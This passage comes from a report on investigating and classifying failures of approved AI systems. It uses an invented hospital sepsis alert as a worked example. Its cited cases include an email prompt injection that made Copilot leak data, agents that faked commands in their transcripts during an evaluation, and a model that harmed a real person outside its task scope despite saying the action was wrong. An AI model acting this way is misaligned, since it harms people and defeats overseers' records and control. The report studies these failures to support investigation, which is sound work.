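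Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices identify the email as the contextual factor but do not explain why Copilot's filters failed to block it. The model may have mistaken the instructions for the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning to determine which happened.

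For an incident report, Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. They want developers to keep much more and to share it with investigators on request:

- every input and output of the model and of the components around it, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers;
- a change log for each version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding;
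- for each tool, what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after.

Keeping all this costs money and raises privacy concerns. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default period, which developers can extend when an incident needs more study, and longer storage for riskier uses such as agents that make purchases. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. If the hospital had such an agreement for its dose-copying program, it would have to keep its own copies.

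Technical logs don't record the decisions people made about the system. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as design changes after release, documented safeguards, lists of assumed risks, and the rules on who could approve a change. For the sepsis alert, the investigator would want both the bed-change setting and the minutes of the meeting that introduced the rule.

### Building the timeline

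A timeline combines records from several systems whose clocks may disagree, so the investigator looks for an event that two of the systems recorded. Suppose the emergency department's record shows the man arriving at 22:31 and the bed-tracking system shows 22:28. The bed-tracking clock is three minutes slow, so a bed change it logged at 22:49 happened at 22:52.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
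| 22:40 | The alert flags the man | Alert log |
| 22:52 | A porter moves him to another bay | Bed-tracking system, corrected |
| 22:52 | His alert closes, with no reviewer's name | Alert log |
| 23:05 | Another patient's alert opens, making 20 open alerts | Alert log |
| 23:10 | The 30-minute limit for review passes | Certificate |
| 07:10 | A doctor orders antibiotics | Pharmacy record |

METR's task was harder because the transcripts it received gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

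The timeline should start well before anyone noticed a problem, because a fault may be weeks old by the time a person complains. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The investigator then compares each part of the certificate with the state of the system that night. The software was version 4.1. The man was an adult and stayed in the emergency department, since the porter only moved him between bays. The antibiotic time in his record matches the pharmacy's order time, so the field still has its approved meaning. The certificate has four months left. The only requirement not met was that a clinician review each alert within 30 minutes.

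Investigators also need to check the settings log to see when the bed-change rule was switched on. If someone switched it on after approval, the configuration changed too. If it was already on when the hospital tested the alert, the certificate's validity on this point depends on whether any test patients changed beds.

### Forming rival causes

Each explanation implies something about the records, so the investigator should write down these implications before looking.

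| Possible cause | What the records should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| A timer closes unopened alerts after 12 minutes | Every unopened alert closes at 12 minutes | Some stayed open for 25 minutes |
| The software closes the oldest alert when more than 20 are open | At least 21 alerts open at 22:52 | 20 open |
| The software closes an alert when the patient changes beds | A bed change at 22:52 | A bed change at 22:52 |
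| A clerk closed the alert | A user's name on the closure | No name |

Judging by the records, the bed change is the most likely cause. A list like this includes only the causes the investigator thought of, and safety engineers have developed methods for finding others.

A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works downwards. At each level, the investigator asks which events could have produced the one above. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. For this patient, the tree might begin like this:

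- The man's sepsis goes untreated overnight (AND)
  - No clinician acts on the alert (OR)
    - The alert never reaches a screen
    - A clinician sees the alert and dismisses it
    - The alert closes before anyone sees it (OR: timer, limit on open alerts, bed change, clerk)
  - No clinician recognises the sepsis without the alert

The AND gate at the top shows that the closed alert alone was not enough to cause the harm. Staff could have recognised the sepsis from the man's temperature and blood pressure, so the investigator also has to ask why nobody did.

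Investigators can also use a fault tree to estimate how likely a harm is. Suppose 5.6% of alerts close before anyone sees them, and staff miss 18% of septic patients when they have no alert. Multiplying the two gives about 1%, but only if the events are independent, and a crowded night makes both more likely. Say one night in five is crowded. On those nights 20% of alerts close unseen and staff miss 50% of septic patients without an alert, compared with 2% and 10% on other nights. The averages are still 5.6% and 18%, but the chance of both is 0.2 × 20% × 50% + 0.8 × 2% × 10%, or about 2.2%. Ignoring the shared cause would underestimate the probability of harm by more than half.

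Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) partly because accidents can happen when every component works as specified. She treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. The investigator maps the people, organisations and software that were supposed to control it, along with the instructions that pass down and the information that comes back. For each person or organisation, the investigator asks what they were responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed right with the information they had. Applied to the sepsis alert, this leads to questions such as:

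- Why did it seem reasonable to close alerts when a patient changed beds? Staff may have complained about duplicate alarms.
- What did the night nurse see? A closed alert may look the same on the screen whether or not anyone has reviewed it.
- Who would have found out that alerts were closing unreviewed? If the manager's weekly report counted every closed alert as reviewed, the figures looked better each time the routine failed.
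- Why did nobody ask, before approval, how many ways there were for an alert to close?

The misleading weekly report did not close this man's alert, so it has no obvious place in the fault tree, but it could explain why the hospital failed to notice earlier cases. CAST gives no probabilities, and an investigator can always add another layer of management, so two teams may stop at different levels. For this case, I expect the fault tree to be better at finding how the alert closed, and CAST to be better at finding why the hospital let it close.

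### Replaying the incident

*Replay* means running the system again on the recorded inputs of an incident, unchanged or with one factor altered. The sepsis alert always gives the same output for the same inputs, so one run of each version is enough. The hospital feeds that night's events to a test copy, and the alert closes at 22:52. The hospital then removes the bed change and runs the copy again. The alert stays open at 22:52 but closes at 23:05, because the next patient's alert brings the number open to 21, which is over the limit, and the software closes the oldest alert, which is this patient's. The alert stays open only with both rules switched off. An investigator who relied on the timeline would have fixed the bed-change rule and left the limit in place.

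Programs built on language models are harder to replay because their answers vary from run to run. Even with randomness set to zero, a hosted model can give different answers if the provider's servers round numbers differently. If a program gets a certain letter wrong 8.5% of the time, there is a 41% chance that ten replays will all get it right. It takes 34 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

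The hospital's dose-copying program had copied a dose wrongly from a letter. The hospital compared its current configuration with the approved one and found that the letter scanner and the drug list had both changed. Suppose it replays the letter 200 times with each configuration, and the approved one fails 3 times and the current one 17 times.

*Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of so uneven a split if the configuration made no difference. There were 20 failures in 400 runs. If the configuration is irrelevant, each set of 20 runs is equally likely to be the set that failed, so the chance that exactly *k* of the failures fall in the approved group is

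P(*k*) = C(200, *k*) × C(200, 20 − *k*) / C(400, 20),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For *k* = 3 this is 0.00086, and adding the probabilities for 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.0010. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided probability is about 0.002. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the hospital can conclude that the change of configuration made errors on this letter more common.

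The investigation can't conclude that the change caused this particular error, because the approved configuration sometimes fails too. The approved configuration fails 1.5% of the time and the current one 8.5%, so about 82% of the current configuration's failures are beyond what the approved one would produce. The change is therefore the probable cause. The 82% is imprecise because the approved configuration failed only three times, and the data are compatible with anything from about 40% to 95%.

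The 1.5% is also consistent with the certified error rate of at most 0.1%, which was an average over randomly chosen letters. The hospital chose this letter because the program had already got it wrong, and such letters are probably harder than average.

The test also doesn't show which change was responsible. To find out, the hospital can run the new scanner with the old list and the old scanner with the new list. If the first combination fails 16 times in 200 and the second fails 4 times, the scanner is probably the cause. If both fail about 3 times, the two changes cause the problem only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of its changes to GPT-4o. The hospital should alternate between the configurations on the same day, so that any change by the provider affects them equally. It should also limit the number of changes it tests, because each extra test, like each extra day of monitoring,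 adds a chance of a false alarm.

Replaying an agent brings further problems. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026), a study of 147 incidents on a platform where AI agents write, test and repair software, explains that a replay can restore the files an agent was working on, but the agent then chooses its actions afresh. If it does something it did not do the first time, the log contains no response to that action. Data left over from earlier runs can also spoil a replay. One of the platform's tests kept failing on a correct component because an event log still held entries from previous runs.

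### Replaying an agent with altered facts

AISI avoided some of these problems when it studied its own incident. The study concerns an evaluation with some safeguards switched off, so it does not show how often deployed agents misbehave. Investigators of deployed systems could still use the same method.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined the most serious run, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted a real person unconnected to the test. The model had described its targets as "personas", so one explanation was that it had mistaken real people for part of a simulation.

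A long run produces more text than a model can read at once, so the agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key event, added random selections of up to 16 facts indicating that the person was real or unconnected to the test, and restarted the run. The model then continued as though it had come across those facts earlier. A simulator without internet access generated the responses to the model's commands, so none of its actions could reach anyone. The researchers also asked the model directly, from the same starting point, whether the action was in scope and would do harm.

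If a factual mistake had caused the behaviour, correcting it should have ended the behaviour. After about four added facts, the model usually answered, when asked, that the action would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead with the action in every sample, even with all 16 facts. This is strong evidence that missing information was not the whole cause. It also shows that interviews with a model can mislead investigators, because its answers suggested that it would stop.

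Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. A model may notice that the replies come from a simulator, and the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it noticed too often. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which nobody can independently verify.

### An outside inquiry

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident also concerned an evaluation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test's design contributed to the incident. They interviewed nine researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts.

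OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way contains mostly agents that took part and is of little use for studying the rest. After METR noted the gap, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the agents' shared message board. To estimate what was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

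Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR depended on records that the agents under investigation had tried to change, unlike the Austin investigators, who had footage from bus cameras that Waymo's cars could not alter.

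METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI for its analysis. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its findings. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticized the short visits and narrow scope.

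The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, METR could study the contextual factors and the agents' errors but had little chance to examine the system factors behind them.

### Letting software find the culprit

The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR describes these agents as often unreliable, and their work was difficult to check by hand. One automated search for faked commands missed several cases that METR already knew about. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation. A tool that reads an agent's explanation of its actions may accept it, so investigators should have the tool judge the actions separately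 from the reasoning.

Who&When (2025) is a benchmark for this task. The model must use logs of failed runs by teams of agents to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In the original tests, models named the right agent much more often than the right step. That is a serious limitation for investigators, who need the step to know what to repair.

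Blaming the wrong component for a failure can do damage if the repair is automatic. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, software assigned each failure to the agents it identified as responsible and prompted them to fix it. In one incident, two components were at fault, but the software activated the agents for five, and three of those agents broke code that had been working. The software's assignment rule had selected every component that declared any part in the failing scenario, whether or not it was responsible for the step that failed.

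An investigator can list the steps that should have happened and look for the first one without proof that it did. For a sepsis alert, the software raises the alert, the screen shows it, a clinician opens it, and the clinician records a decision. If the log confirms that the screen showed the alert but not that anyone opened it, the investigator starts with the opening step. This keeps the investigator from blaming a doctor who never had the chance to respond, though it doesn't explain why nobody opened the alert.

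Investigators can test an automated search on known cases. After finding four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched its past transcripts for similar ones. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. If it had missed one of the four, its failure to find new ones would have been weak evidence that there were none. Still, four cases are a small test, and they don't show whether the search would find incidents of a different kind.

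### Testing the diagnosis

An explanation may fit the known facts only because the investigator built it from them. Shaikh and colleagues used a diagnosis to predict, before the next run, the corrected value that a failing test would give. The prediction was correct three times.

The hospital can do the same with past records. If the bed-change rule closed the man's alert, it should also have closed the unreviewed alert of every other patient who changed beds, in the same minute as the move. Suppose the department had 31 such patients last month. If all 31 alerts closed in the minute of the move, the records strongly support the diagnosis. If only 20 did, something else must also determine whether the rule takes effect, and the investigator still has to find it.

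Shaikh and colleagues also confirmed diagnoses by undoing the repair and checking that the failure returned. They required every safeguard added after an incident to react when they reintroduced the fault, and they deleted two safeguards that no reintroduced fault could trigger. The hospital might respond to this incident with a monitor that reports any alert that closes without a reviewer's name. On a test copy, it should turn the bed-change rule back on and check that the monitor reports the closure, because a monitor that misses it would give staff false confidence.

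These checks worked on one platform, whose builders also diagnosed its failures. Shaikh and colleagues consider this lack of independence the main limitation of their study. They kept a record of diagnoses that later measurements disproved, including one that wrongly concluded a component had published the same event twice. The record spares later investigators from following the same false leads and gives readers some idea of how often the team's first guess was wrong.

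The record should also include any remaining uncertainties. AISI's incident report lists several contributing factors, including a faulty description that made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route in some runs. The report adds that the faulty description can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

For the 58-year-old man, replay shows that his alert would have closed at 23:05 even if he had stayed in the same bed. It can't show whether a clinician would have opened the alert in those extra 13 minutes, or whether earlier antibiotics would have spared him harm. The hospital could have judged the first question better with a log of who had the alert list on screen that night, and it can start keeping one now.

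## Assigning a class, and how well it can be done

Replay and records can show how a failure happened, but the hospital also needs to know what the failure means for its approval. To determine that, an investigator must assign the failure a class. Two investigators with the same facts should assign the same class, but many incidents fit more than one definition, so investigators need a fixed order of questions.

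They begin by choosing a certificate and checking that it had not expired. As the GPT-4o update showed, one event can be drift for a customer and a faulty approval for the supplier. They then ask:

1. Did the evidence support the claim that failed, on the day of issue? If not, the class is *unsound certificate*.
2. Did the case lie within the approved conditions, and the action within the permitted scope, as written on that day? If not, it is a *boundary breach*.
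3. Did the fields, labels, terms and rules involved still mean what they meant at approval? If not, and restoring the old meaning removes the failure, it is a *semantic change*.
4. Had the data, the world or the deployed system changed in any other way? If so, and the change probably caused the failure, it is *drift*.
5. Did the system break a rule that allowed no exceptions? If so, it is a *rule violation*.
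6. Did the certificate allow for this kind of failure, and does the number of failures fit the certified rate? If so, it is a *residual failure*. If not, the class is undetermined.

The first class that fits becomes the main class. The investigator still works through the remaining questions, to list other causes that contributed.

The order of the questions follows from the definitions. The boundary question comes first because a certificate does not cover cases outside its conditions, so the investigator can call such a case a boundary breach without showing why the system failed. The investigator checks for changed meanings before drift because a semantic change also changes the data, and a statistical monitor often cannot tell the two apart. Drift comes before rule violation because the approvers never examined how the changed system follows its rules.

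The questions about meanings and drift require a causal link to the failure because something always changes after approval. Within six months of approving its dose-copying program, the hospital had a new letter scanner and a new drug list. Without the causal link, nearly every failure would count as drift, and investigators would rarely reach the last two questions.

Hua (2026) describes a similar problem in *Beyond the Agent Harness*. Hua runs a pipeline in which AI agents write software for six projects, and wrote an ordered set of tests for deciding which layer of the system a failure came from. One test was whether the failure concerned a single run of an agent, and a later one was whether the model itself had made the error. Every model error happens during some run, so it could be classified under the earlier test before anyone reached the later one. Hua revised the tests to remove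 this conflict and several others.

The causal link also matters for the technician's unapproved update to the sepsis alert. If replay shows that version 4.1 would also have missed the patient that version 4.2 missed, the update did not cause the harm, and the investigator moves on to the remaining questions. The hospital still has to deal with the unapproved version.

An investigator can tell a semantic change from an unsound certificate by when the fault arose. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages a practice stock account at live market prices. One of its strategies gave the target share of a stock as a decimal, 0.2, but wrote its limits as percentages, such as 12. A decimal share is always below 12, so the limits never took effect. The mismatch existed from the start, so an investigator would question the strategy's approval rather than look for a later change.

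### Two incidents that fit two classes

Suppose a children's hospital near the invented hospital closes its emergency unit, and more parents bring sick children to the adult department. Over the next year the alert scores 240 patients with sepsis and misses 54 of them, or 22.5%. The certificate allows 15%, and chance alone would produce a count this high only about 0.1% of the time. This looks like drift, and the mix of patients has changed.

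Classifying each miss separately gives a different answer. Of the 240 patients, 200 were adults, and the alert missed 30 of them, which is exactly 15%. The other 40 were children, and it missed 24. Each of those 24 misses is a boundary breach, because the certificate covers only adults. The investigator takes the 30 adult misses through the remaining questions and, if nothing else turns up, counts them as residual failures. The investigator also lists the closure as a contributing cause of the breaches. The closure has not weakened the claim about adults, so retraining the adult alert would not help.

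A redefined label can also look like drift. Suppose the hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis in January, and the alert's measured sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%. A monitor flags concept drift because patients with the same readings are now more likely to carry the label. To find out whether the patients or the definition changed, clinicians apply both definitions to a sample of charts from before and after January, without seeing the dates or the alert's scores.

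| Sensitivity of the alert | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before January | 85% | 71% |
| Patients after January | 84% | 70% |

Sensitivity varies with the definition and hardly at all with the date, so this is a semantic change. If the patients had changed instead, the two columns would match and the rows would differ. The incident might involve a woman who counts as septic only under the new definition, whom the alert did not flag and doctors treated late. Under the definition the hospital approved, not flagging her was correct.

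### When to record several causes

Hua originally defined the origin of a failure as the earliest cause whose correction alone would have prevented it. The 58-year-old man's closed alert has no such cause, because in replay the alert stayed open only when both the bed-change rule and the limit on open alerts were switched off. Hua's revised rules allow the answers "multiple" and "undetermined", with a list of contributing causes.

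Investigators should list several causes when correcting any one of them would have prevented the harm, so that the hospital can choose which to correct. They should also list several when correcting one alone would not have been enough, so that the hospital knows it must correct them all.

It also helps to record how each cause contributed to a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates, and divides the causes of each failure into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. In one case, a malformed character made a request to a language model fail. The program wrote its error messages into the same stream as its data, so the next model received error messages instead of notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent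 it to the user as a routine report.

Removing the malformed character would have fixed only that night's report, since some other bad input would eventually have made a request fail. Sending error messages to a separate stream kept failed requests from causing the same problem. Wu traces every recurrence in the records to a repair that dealt only with the trigger.

Each cause also needs a level of confidence. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), analysts marked every annotation as "known" or "potential". For the first 41 incidents, taken from the AI Incident Database, they recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Slightly more than half of all their annotations were "potential".

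A long incident may need a separate class for each period. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a system can change several times while an incident continues. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say precisely when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. If someone had certified the algorithm, an investigator could not tell which accusations followed which version.

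### Attack or accident

The investigator should record whether the failure was an "attack", an "accident" or "unknown" separately from its class, because an attacker can cause any class of failure that happens after approval. An attacker can send inputs from outside the approved conditions, swap the model, trick the system into breaking a rule or change what a database field stands for. The same failures also happen by accident. Investigators can assign the class from evidence about the certificate and the system, but they need evidence about a person to establish intent.

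Schemes that mix the two make attacks hard to count. Paul and Nandy classify context poisoned by an injected instruction as a retrieval failure, and manipulation that gets past a model's safety rules as a generation failure. The Med Device Online column lists "adversarial boundary breach" as a type of error, but data poisoning and prompt injection as origins of errors. The AI Incident Database's taxonomy of technical causes has a different problem, however. Paeth and colleagues explain that it does not fit incidents such as malicious deepfakes, in which the AI system worked and a person misused it.

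The class of an attack depends on what the certificate covered. If the hospital approved its dose-copying program only for genuine referral letters, a forged letter with hidden instructions is outside the certified conditions, and an error on it is a boundary breach. If the hospital also certified that the program resists such letters, the attack is inside the conditions, and the investigator moves on to the other questions. The comparison with the certified error rate then needs care, because the hospital measured that rate on randomly drawn letters and an attacker chooses which letters to send.

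### What existing schemes sort by

Pittaras and McGregor sort incidents by the system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. Public reports often omit technical details, so analysts using this scheme infer likely causes from earlier incidents with the same goal. Bajaj sorts by the layer of the system that failed, so that a report reaches the team responsible for that layer. Paul and Nandy sort by the boundary between components where the failure began. The scheme in Med Device Online, written for quality systems at medical companies, has separate fields for the type of error and the component where it arose.

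| Scheme | What it sorts by | Entries closest to a change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pittaras and McGregor | Technical cause | Concept drift |
| Bajaj | Layer of the system | Silent update by the provider; shift in the inputs |
| Paul and Nandy | Boundary between components | Outdated search index; changed format of a tool's data |
| Med Device Online | Type of error, and component where it arose | Silent model update; shift in the data; outdated information |

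The counselling service described earlier soundly tested ChatGPT in March 2025, a month before the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In Bajaj's scheme, the event is model drift caused by a provider's silent update. In the Med Device Online scheme, the origin could be the supplier, which includes silent updates, or the model's own operation, which includes sycophancy. Paul and Nandy would include the event only if the service had connected ChatGPT to another AI component. Pittaras and McGregor's analysts would look for a technical cause, such as training on users' ratings.

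All of these entries would be the same if the service had approved ChatGPT without testing it. The schemes can therefore record that something changed, but not whether a valid approval came before the change. The Med Device Online scheme could most easily record this, because a medical quality system already holds each tool's validation records and documented purpose. It would need two more fields, one to identify the certificate and one for the result of checking its evidence. The other schemes would need the same fields, and somebody would also have to obtain the approval documents.

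Adding these fields would not make the original ones redundant. "Outdated search index" tells an engineer where to look, and "drift" does not.

### How often investigators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two people who sort the same cases with *Cohen's kappa*. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

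A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Bajaj asked an engineer at Meta to sort 20 of the incidents, and the engineer matched Bajaj's labels on all 20. This gives a κ of 1, where κ corrects for the 21% agreement expected by chance. With 18 matches, κ would have been 0.87. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper Bajaj cites. The sample covered five of the six classes, because the collection contained no real incidents of the sixth, operational failures.

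Paul and Nandy report that two researchers who coded incidents independently reached a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their codes. Two investigators at different hospitals who never discuss their codes would probably agree less often.

After freezing the rules, Hua had two AI coders who had no such contact, both from the same model family, apply them separately to descriptions of 20 published incidents. For each incident, the coders recorded where the defect arose, which layer's safeguard should have caught it and which layer the repair changed. They agreed on 56 of the 60 answers, with kappas from 0.86 to 0.93. But in 30 of those 56 cases, both coders found that the record did not contain a definite answer. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 26 of 28.

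Hua then rewrote the rules to remove the conflicts this check had exposed, and two fresh AI coders applied the new version to the same incidents. The kappas fell to between 0.78 and 0.85. The new rules settled all four earlier disagreements but produced new ones, some about what counts as a repair. Because Hua wrote these rules after seeing the incidents, the repeat was not an independent test. No human coders have yet tried either version.

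Nobody has tested the six questions above on real incidents. Two investigators might often agree just because both kept answering "undetermined", so a trial should report agreement on definite answers separately. It should also use fresh incidents after every change to the questions.

### How long failures stay hidden

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and classed 51% as silent. On average, staff took 4.2 days to detect a silent failure, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes they took to detect a crash. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted staff. Failures that nobody noticed are therefore missing, which probably makes both the silent share and the average delay too low. The company incidents also came from only a few organisations.

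Bajaj's 53% is similar. It covers the 36 real incidents in a collection of 50. The other 14 are synthetic composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company experience. Five of the 36 are failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj's scheme classes as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 were silent, or 45%. The real incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, so severe cases are over-represented.

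Wu wrote full postmortems of 22 failures over eight weeks in 2026. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. A person reading the output found about 70% of them, but other systems may have a less attentive reader. Wu selected only silent failures, so the study cannot show what share of all failures are silent. Wu and an AI assistant classified the failures without an independent coder.

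Zhang's account of the trading agent lists 20 defects and incidents, six of which appeared in live operation. The operator found three of the six by hand. In the most instructive one, four strategies stayed in "draft" status for days, so the orders meant to limit losses were inactive while every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator is also an author of the study, and the account held no real money.

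The same study comes closest to tracking the results of approved changes. Over five weeks, automatic checks approved all 56 changes that the agent made to its own strategies in its nightly reviews. These included 19 new trading rules, 11 of which the operator later removed, typically about eight days after the agent added them. The removals don't give a failure rate, because an operator may remove a rule that worked. The checks also tested only the form of each change, such as whether the agent had tried to give itself more authority.

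None of these studies measures the share of failures that followed a valid certificate, because none compared its incidents with an approval and the evidence behind it. Measuring that share would require a defined group of approved systems, their certificates, and every known incident and near miss over a fixed period. Two investigators would then have to classify each incident and near miss independently of each other.

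### When two runs leave identical records

Investigators cannot classify some incidents, however carefully they read the logs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system's own record cannot always show whether the system still serves its authorised goal. The paper uses "drift" for any departure from that goal, which is broader than this report's use of the word.

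The argument uses pairs of runs. Suppose an agent's job is to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. In one run the alias leads to service A, and in the other it leads to service B. The agent sends the same commands and receives the same replies in both, so the logs are identical, but only the first run did what the operator wanted. A monitor that reads only the log has to give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same log does not help.

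Information from outside the log can settle the matter. Li and colleagues show that a correct verdict is possible exactly when no two runs share both the log and the outside information but differ in whether the system kept to its goal. They name three sources of such information:

- An *authenticated identity* shows which service the alias reached.
- *Reliable labels*, such as confirmed diagnoses, separate two patients with identical readings of whom only one has sepsis.
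- An *authorised specification* states what the system should do or what a term should mean, such as a written definition of "antibiotic time" at the invented hospital.

If the alias pointed to service A at approval and somebody later pointed it to service B, the incident would be a semantic change, because the name stayed the same while the service it referred to changed. An investigator cannot detect this from a log that contains only the name.

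The proof applies only where two such runs can occur, which Li and colleagues say has to be established for each deployment. It also rules out only a verdict that is right every time, so an investigator who checks a sample of runs against reliable labels can still estimate how often the system goes wrong.

Poor record-keeping can also leave a failure's origin undetermined, even when the necessary information once existed. In Hua's pipeline, one set of tests produced 9 failures and 10 errors in a restricted computing environment, but 7 failures and 12 errors in another. Although the environment looked like the cause, Hua recorded the origin as undetermined because the report did not state which tests had failed or whether the code or its settings had also changed.

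### Whether every failure is an incomplete specification

One objection to the whole scheme is that every failure after approval shows that the approvers left something out. On this view, they could have set a minimum rate of sepsis, fixed the meaning of each field and tested every combination of rules. There would then be only one class, incomplete specification, and using the others would excuse the certifier by shifting blame to patients, suppliers or the passage of time.

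The objection has some support. The invented hospital never wrote down the mix of patients that made its alert useful, and the Ariane 5 partners agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of a specification. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's automated audit, as it stood beforehand, could not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 of them, the cause was something nobody had thought to audit.

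But the objection is wrong about several kinds of failure. The hospital did restrict its alert to adults, but a clerk registered a child. The rule for school buses was clear, but on 12 January 2026 a remote assistant told a Waymo car that the bus had no active signals. In a residual failure, the approvers specified the error rate and accepted it.

For the remaining cases, the best reply is Hua's distinction between the origin of a failure and the safeguard that should have stopped it. The investigator records a missing check as a *control gap*, separately from the origin. If every failure that a check could have caught counted as caused by the missing check, the claim that missing checks cause failures would be true by definition. The single label "incomplete specification" would also be little use for repair, because the hospital could not tell from it whether to keep children out of the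 alert, send it the order time again or retrain it.

Approvers also cannot specify decisions that other people have not yet made. Li and colleagues write that an authorised revision of a goal sets a new reference for judging later behaviour. If a medical body redefines sepsis in January, using the old definition did not make the hospital's approval from the previous spring incomplete.

The objection is correct that a label such as "drift" may end the inquiry into the people who approved the system. To prevent this, the investigator should record the control gap for every class. The failure after the walk-in clinic closed, for example, is classed as drift, but the hospital may still be at fault if it knew that the alert's usefulness depended on the mix of patients and nobody monitored that mix.

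The investigator should use documents written before the incident to judge what the approvers knew or should have known, because almost any omission looks obvious afterwards. Often the investigator will not find an answer. For 10 of the 18 failures that Hua coded from the pipeline, the records did not show which safeguard should have caught the defect.

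## Repair, re-approval and reporting

The class of an incident tells the hospital which repair to try and which parts of the certificate need new evidence.

### Matching the repair to the class

| Class | Repair | What to approve again |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary breach | Enforce the limit, for example by refusing to score anyone under 18 | Nothing for adults; children only if the hospital wants to include them |
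| Drift in the world | Recalibrate, move the threshold or retrain | The performance figures, on recent patients |
| Drift in the deployed system | Restore the approved version or test the new one | Every claim that the change could affect |
| Rule violation | Correct the behaviour and add the rule to the checked properties | The rule, and anything the correction affects |
| Semantic change | Restore the old meaning or restate the specification | Every claim that uses the term |
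| Unsound certificate | Stop relying on the unsupported claim and collect the missing evidence | The unsupported claim |
| Residual failure | None, unless the hospital decides that the accepted rate is too high | The accepted rate, if it changes |

Software usually enforces a limit better than people do. On a crowded night, a clerk can overlook a notice that the sepsis alert is for adults only, but the alert can check every patient's date of birth. If the patient is a child, it should also display a message that it has not scored them, because staff could mistake a blank space for a low risk.

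After a rule violation, the hospital should test whether the rule is followed across the situations it covers, as well as testing the fix. After Waymo's recall fixed a conflict between two rules, one of its cars passed a stopped school bus for a different reason. For the 58-year-old man's alert, the hospital would test whether a clinician reviews every alert within 30 minutes, including when patients change beds and when more than 20 alerts are open.

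Companies sometimes choose a repair without diagnosing the cause. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compares the responses to AI incidents reported in 6,893 news articles with a published list of remedies compiled from 13 existing frameworks. About 40% of the study's 23,994 labels were for responses missing from that list. The new categories include avoidance, denial, and restricting a system or its features, which is the natural remedy for a boundary breach. Because the counts come from press coverage, famous incidents may weigh more than obscure ones. The counts also do not measure whether the responses stopped the failures.

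### Retraining on a redefined field

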